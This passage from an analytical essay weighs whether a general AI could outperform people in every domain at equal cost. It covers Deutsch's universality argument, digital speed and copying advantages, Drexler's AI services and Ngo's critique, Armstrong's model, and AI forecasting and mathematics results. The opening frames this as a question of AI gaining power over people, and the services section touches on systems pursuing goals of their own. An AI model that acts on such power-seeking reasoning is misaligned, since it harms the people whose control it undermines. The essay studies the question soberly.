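A system might also gain power without dominating human cognition. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who turned fairly small advantages into control over others.

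The two claims about cognition leave open which people the AI has to match. Bostrom defines superintelligence as outperforming "the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain", which is much harder than outperforming a typical adult. A team of experts with computers would be even harder to beat. The people in the comparison must not be allowed to use the AI itself, because they could then match it by giving it every question, and no AI would ever count as dominant.

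### Universality on both sides

One argument for step 7 is that a general AI can run any program, so it could run one that does whatever a human brain does. This would give dominance, however much computation it took, if such a program exists and the AI can obtain it. The Church–Turing thesis of 1936 doesn't show that the program exists, because it covers only calculation by rote. The physicist David Deutsch defends a stronger principle, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. This would include the processes in a brain, but nobody has a complete description of a brain.

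Likewise, a person with enough paper can run any program, including the AI's, so neither dominates the other if we ignore the time and effort required. But Meta's Muse Spark Open needs about 84 billion operations for each token, so a person doing one operation a second without a break would take about 2,700 years to produce the first token.

Deutsch thinks that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood, and that no other mind could therefore surpass them in kind. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Patel, he gives the half of his argument that concerns hardware. He argues that brains can run any program, so their only limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. If another mind had special hardware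 that people lack, perhaps for mathematical insight, that hardware would work by exchanging signals with the rest of the mind, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do its job in a human brain.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that human brains can't understand some aspects of reality, just as a chimpanzee's can't understand quantum theory. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it is something else, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world can't be explained at all, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

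The argument about understanding is weaker than the one about hardware. Quantum theory can be explained, but chimpanzees can't understand it. Rees could say the same about people and some other theory while still accepting that the world is explicable. Deutsch therefore needs a separate reason to think human understanding has no upper limit.

Computational universality doesn't provide that reason. In the online discussion of Deutsch's passage, one commenter says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time they could probably compute A(5, 5), a value of the Ackermann function far too large to write out in digits, but still couldn't make any sense of the result. Another commenter answers that Deutsch takes explaining to involve more than computing. That is a fair reading, but then the theorems about universal machines no longer support the claim. People can't check the claim by introspection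 either, since nobody can list the ideas that people are unable to have.

Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked Deutsch whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could learn to, unless they had brain damage. He compared them with an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it.

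Step 7 could be true even if Deutsch is right about what people could eventually come to do, because dominance at equal cost concerns what they can do with the time and money they have. For example, someone who could learn Mandarin but never will is still worse at Mandarin than an AI that speaks it.

### Speed, copying and design

Bostrom draws a similar distinction in a later book, also called *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to the book, he separates a mind's direct reach, the tasks it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after building a better mind. He thinks different forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach but are good at different tasks.

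The book lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor completes about two billion cycles. A brain therefore has to do most of its work in parallel, because it can fit no more than about a hundred sequential steps into anything it does in under a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, compared with 300 million for light. If a signal has to cross a mind and return within ten milliseconds, a biological brain can be at most 60 centimetres across, but an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet. People can also hold only four or five items in working memory at once.

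People can copy a trained program in minutes, whereas each human child has to learn everything from the beginning. Every hour, a billion copies could pool what they had learned. Bostrom adds that a digital mind could have new specialised modules. People see effortlessly because a large part of the brain is dedicated to vision, but they have to rely on what he calls "clunky general-purpose cognition" for engineering and business strategy.

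Yudkowsky and Soares put a number on the speed advantage. Transistors can switch more than a billion times a second, and they take the fastest neurons to fire about a hundred times a second. Suppose it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one firing. Then

1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

so a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They present this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a prediction. The calculation also leaves out the amount of hardware. They imagine hundreds of transistors for each neuron, and a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, so the machine would need tens of trillions of transistors before anyone had connected them.

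Deutsch would reply that people can adopt the same technology. However, Kaj Sotala points out that the owner of a digital mind can move it to a faster computer, while nobody can drastically upgrade a brain. People can use a fast computer as a tool, but they still have to read its output at human speed. The digital mind has the advantage until someone finds a way to connect brains and computers much more closely.

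A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human won't finish every project 10,000 times faster. If a research project needs nine years of human thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, the faster mind would do the thinking in about eight hours but still wait a year for the experiments. It would finish the project only about ten times faster.

Copying an AI has limits as well. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter counted significant advances in several published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, which would mean total output had hardly changed. The commenter blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb so many results. Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and a physicist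 described how each publishable experiment on graphene had been much harder than the last. AI copies that share memories might avoid the problem of absorbing results, but they would find the remaining discoveries harder, just as people do.

Whether an AI has these advantages at equal cost depends partly on how much computing it takes to match a brain, and estimates differ widely. Sotala cites Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that simulating a brain would most likely take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, instead compares a computer and a brain on the same task. Recognising objects in ten pictures a second takes a computer about 10¹⁰ operations a second. If the same work occupies about a thousandth of a brain, the whole brain is equivalent to about 10¹³ operations a second, and a machine that cost $150,000 in 2017 had a hundred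 times that capacity. The thousandth is a rough guess. The lower estimate also assumes that a program can do the brain's work without imitating its biology, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate is for a simulation that does imitate it.

Whether an AI compares well with a person can also depend on whether we measure energy or money. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A computer that draws 1,000 watts uses 50 times as much power, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs ten cents an hour, far less than a typical hourly wage.

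### From modules to dominance

Step 7 may also follow from step 6. If a general AI can build or call a specialist for any domain, it seems bound to be at least as good in each domain as the best specialist there, and so at least as good as people.

Let s(d) be the score of the best available specialist in domain d, h(d) the score of the people in the comparison, and r(d) whatever the AI loses by picking the wrong specialist, misdescribing the problem or misreading the answer. When it relies on specialists, the AI matches people in every domain only if

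s(d) − r(d) ≥ h(d) for every d

A specialist that succeeds 97 per cent of the time beats a person who succeeds 95 per cent of the time. But if the AI loses three percentage points in handing the work to the specialist, it succeeds 94 per cent of the time and does worse than the person.

The inequality also fails wherever no specialist is as good as people. An AI that can call every existing program is only as good as the existing programs. One that can build new specialists needs training data, a way of testing them and enough computing power, and some domains offer little of the first two. (An AI that could hire human experts would match them everywhere, but that would say nothing about its own cognition.)

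People can use many of the same specialised modules as a general AI. Anyone with a laptop can run Stockfish, so a person using Stockfish and an AI using it are equally good at chess. To have an advantage, the AI has to be better at using its tools, faster, or cheaper.

Many tasks also don't belong to any one domain. In the LessWrong discussion of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, one commenter gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. The planner has to decide how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Specialists could do each of these jobs well, but none of them could decide how to divide the time. That decision requires some understanding of all three jobs, so the general part of the system has to make it. If that part is worse at planning than a human, the specialists may not make up for it.

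### When a narrow AI is more powerful than a general one

Armstrong added a small model to that essay to show how general intelligence could turn out to be a poor investment. An AI has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Its power is the product of the three, so a serious weakness in one reduces the value of the others. Armstrong then supposes that the following three AIs take equal effort to build:

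| How power depends on the abilities | (10, 10, 10) | (20, 20, 5) | (100, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (Armstrong's rule) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Sum | 30 | 45 | 110 |
| Weakest ability | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Under Armstrong's rule, the most specialised AI is the most powerful. Its lead is larger if power is the sum of the abilities, and disappears if power depends on the weakest ability, as it might when every part of a plan must succeed.

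The result depends mostly on the assumption about effort. If effort were the total of the three abilities, 30 points could produce (10, 10, 10), with a power of 1,000, or (20, 5, 5), with a power of 500, so the generalist would win. An AI with abilities (x, 5, 5) beats the generalist only if 25x is more than 1,000, which means x must be above 40. Giving up five points in each of two abilities must therefore raise the third by more than 30 points. Armstrong suggests that this could happen if social intelligence is fairly easy to build but depends on a delicate balance that other abilities would upset, or if AIs find it easier to improve themselves in narrow domains.

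The model also assumes that specialists combine badly. Armstrong supposes that merging (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5), whose power of 2,205 is lower than the 2,500 each had alone. A merger that kept both abilities at 23 would have a power of 2,645, so even a modest improvement in how well specialists work together reverses the result. A perfect merger would give (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

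Since 2014, AI agents have run protein-design programs and rebuilt factoring software without losing most of what those programs can do. This is evidence that a general AI can be combined with specialised modules without such large losses. However, those programs take in a file and return a file. Combining social and scientific skill in one negotiation could be much harder.

Armstrong's model compares AIs with each other, but it can also include people. Suppose people score (12, 12, 12), which gives a power of 1,728. The (100, 5, 5) AI is then more powerful than people but does not dominate them, because they are better at two of the three abilities. An AI with (13, 13, 13) dominates people in every ability, yet its power is 2,197, less than the specialist's 2,500.

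One commenter thought that human history counts against the model. People use the same kind of brain to become chemical engineers and programmers, and did so before evolution could produce a specialist in either. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, and that human societies took a long time to build up their current power. Both could be right, since a general ability can be valuable at human level without being the most efficient way for engineers to make further progress.

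### Many services and no dominant agent

Drexler describes a future, which he calls comprehensive AI services, in which AI systems together surpass people at practically everything but no single system does. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, with bounded resources. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can keep growing to cover new tasks. Drexler writes that "comprehensive" is, by design, effectively equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

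He also explains how such a collection could find the right service for a task:

1. A neural network turns a description of each service into a list of numbers, which is its position in a space with many dimensions.
2. It turns each new task into a position in the same space, so that tasks end up near the services that suit them.
3. The system searches for the nearest services. By 2019, an algorithm could find the 100 nearest of more than ten million positions in milliseconds on a single processor.
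4. If nothing is near enough, a slower and more expensive service trains a new one to fill the gap.

Comparing positions is a simple operation that works for every subject, so it partly answers Fodor's worry about what sends each problem to the right module. The network in the second step still has to recognise what kind of task it is.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo on the blog Thinking Complete, accepts that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any one system can do everything. But Ngo expects unified systems to overtake these services. To write the post, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it, and doesn't see how to divide that work between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays. People also use the same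 faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, building those faculties once, in a system that can pick up new tasks quickly, is more efficient.

Ngo also doubts that the services would stay as bounded as Drexler hopes. Large, unfamiliar projects would need an overseer to combine the services, and it would have to understand the world broadly and be able to carry out long plans. Companies would also have a reason to remove people from the process, including a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's advice or another's execution of it.

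Four years later, Drexler reviewed *Reframing Superintelligence* in the light of language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He admits that this significantly weakens his argument that putting broad abilities into a single system would be needlessly complex, though he doesn't think it decisive. He also notes that developers still adapt general models to particular tasks through further training and instructions.

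Ngo predicted the technology better than Drexler did on this point, but their disagreement matters less for cognition than for power. If a collection of services does at least as well as people in every domain and has a seamless interface, a user has no reason to care whether it is one system or thousands. The way its parts are organised does, however, strongly affect whether it could pursue goals of its own. Drexler himself warns that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make unsafe agents easier to build.

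### How much room there is above human performance

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason to doubt that AI will far outperform people. They don't think chess, where computers play far better than people, is typical. They argue that in many important tasks, people are already close to the best possible performance because the remaining error comes from chance. Their two main examples are forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests, and they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at either.

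Forecasting is a good test because one can calculate the limit. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, someone who says 60 per cent scores 0.22 on average, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.21, which is the best average possible at any level of intelligence.

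However, the chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the 70 per cent events are a mixture, half with a chance of 95 per cent and half with a chance of 45 per cent, and a better-informed forecaster can tell them apart. The best possible score then falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. So an AI that reads more, or sees connections that people miss, could still forecast better than people where they seem to have reached the limit.

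Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares forecasting in sport and geopolitics. In sport, prediction markets beat a constant guess of 50 per cent by only 0.04 points. On Metaculus, a forecasting website where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat a simple baseline by 0.13 points. An estimate of the remaining room for improvement based on sport therefore doesn't carry over to politics. The post concludes that people shouldn't expect miracles, but that further gains of normal size are possible.

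Limited room to improve on human performance is also a weaker objection to step 7 than it seems, because dominance requires only doing at least as well as people. If people are near the limit in some domain and an AI reaches it, the AI meets the definition there, although its lead is tiny. It could also cost less than people.

### Forecasting in 2026

AI forecasters improved quickly. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public fell from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench, a public ranking, in the year or so to October 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026, AI was approaching the combined forecast of Metaculus's users but still far behind professional forecasters.

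The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. AI systems had matched them in May on questions generated automatically from data, such as economic series. By the time of this announcement, an AI system also ranked above them on questions taken from forecasting platforms, which more often call for judgement about unusual events.

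Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It said that many of the platform questions were also about data, not the unfamiliar situations its clients ask about. It also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices, and so getting credit for the judgement of the people who set them. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the current market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, where 1 would be a perfect match. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the objection is sound until someone tests the leading systems without access to prices.

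*AI is Not Normal Technology* treats Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, and compares them with the history of chess. This is premature for forecasting, where they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. Parity would be expected if both were near the limit, but it would also appear briefly if AI were on its way to overtaking people. Later rankings should help to distinguish these two cases, because bots near the limit would stop improving.

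### Mathematics, software and the remaining human leads

It was clearly possible to do much better at mathematics than humans had. In October and November 2026, AI companies and mathematicians using AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, proved that VP ≠ VNP, and proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. However, this list includes only successes, and OpenAI's system failed on most of the problems it was given.

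Solving famous problems is also only part of mathematics. Mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking and build theories that make later problems easier. These results don't measure either skill, and they don't show how much the solutions cost.

The evaluator METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled humans. An AI model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons have grown quickly since. In contest programming, OpenAI's models have beaten the best university team.

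How useful a 50 per cent success rate is depends on whether someone can check the answers. Suppose an AI attempts a job for $5 and succeeds half the time, while a person charges $100 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If a reliable check costs $1 and the AI's attempts are independent, it needs two attempts on average, so a correct result costs about $12. The AI is then cheaper and more reliable than the person. Without a check, the AI's answer is as likely to be wrong as right, and the buyer may prefer to pay the $100.

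This may be why AI has most clearly outperformed people in mathematics and programming, where computers can check proofs and run programs. Results there are therefore a poor guide to work such as managing a team or judging which research project is worth funding, where nobody knows for years whether a decision was good.

In some cases, AI may also do excellent work but cost more than people with the same tools. Claude's protein designs are one such case if Wilke's estimate of the cost of doing without Claude still holds after adding an expert's time. Step 7 is a claim about every domain, so a single lasting exception of this kind would make dominance at equal cost false.
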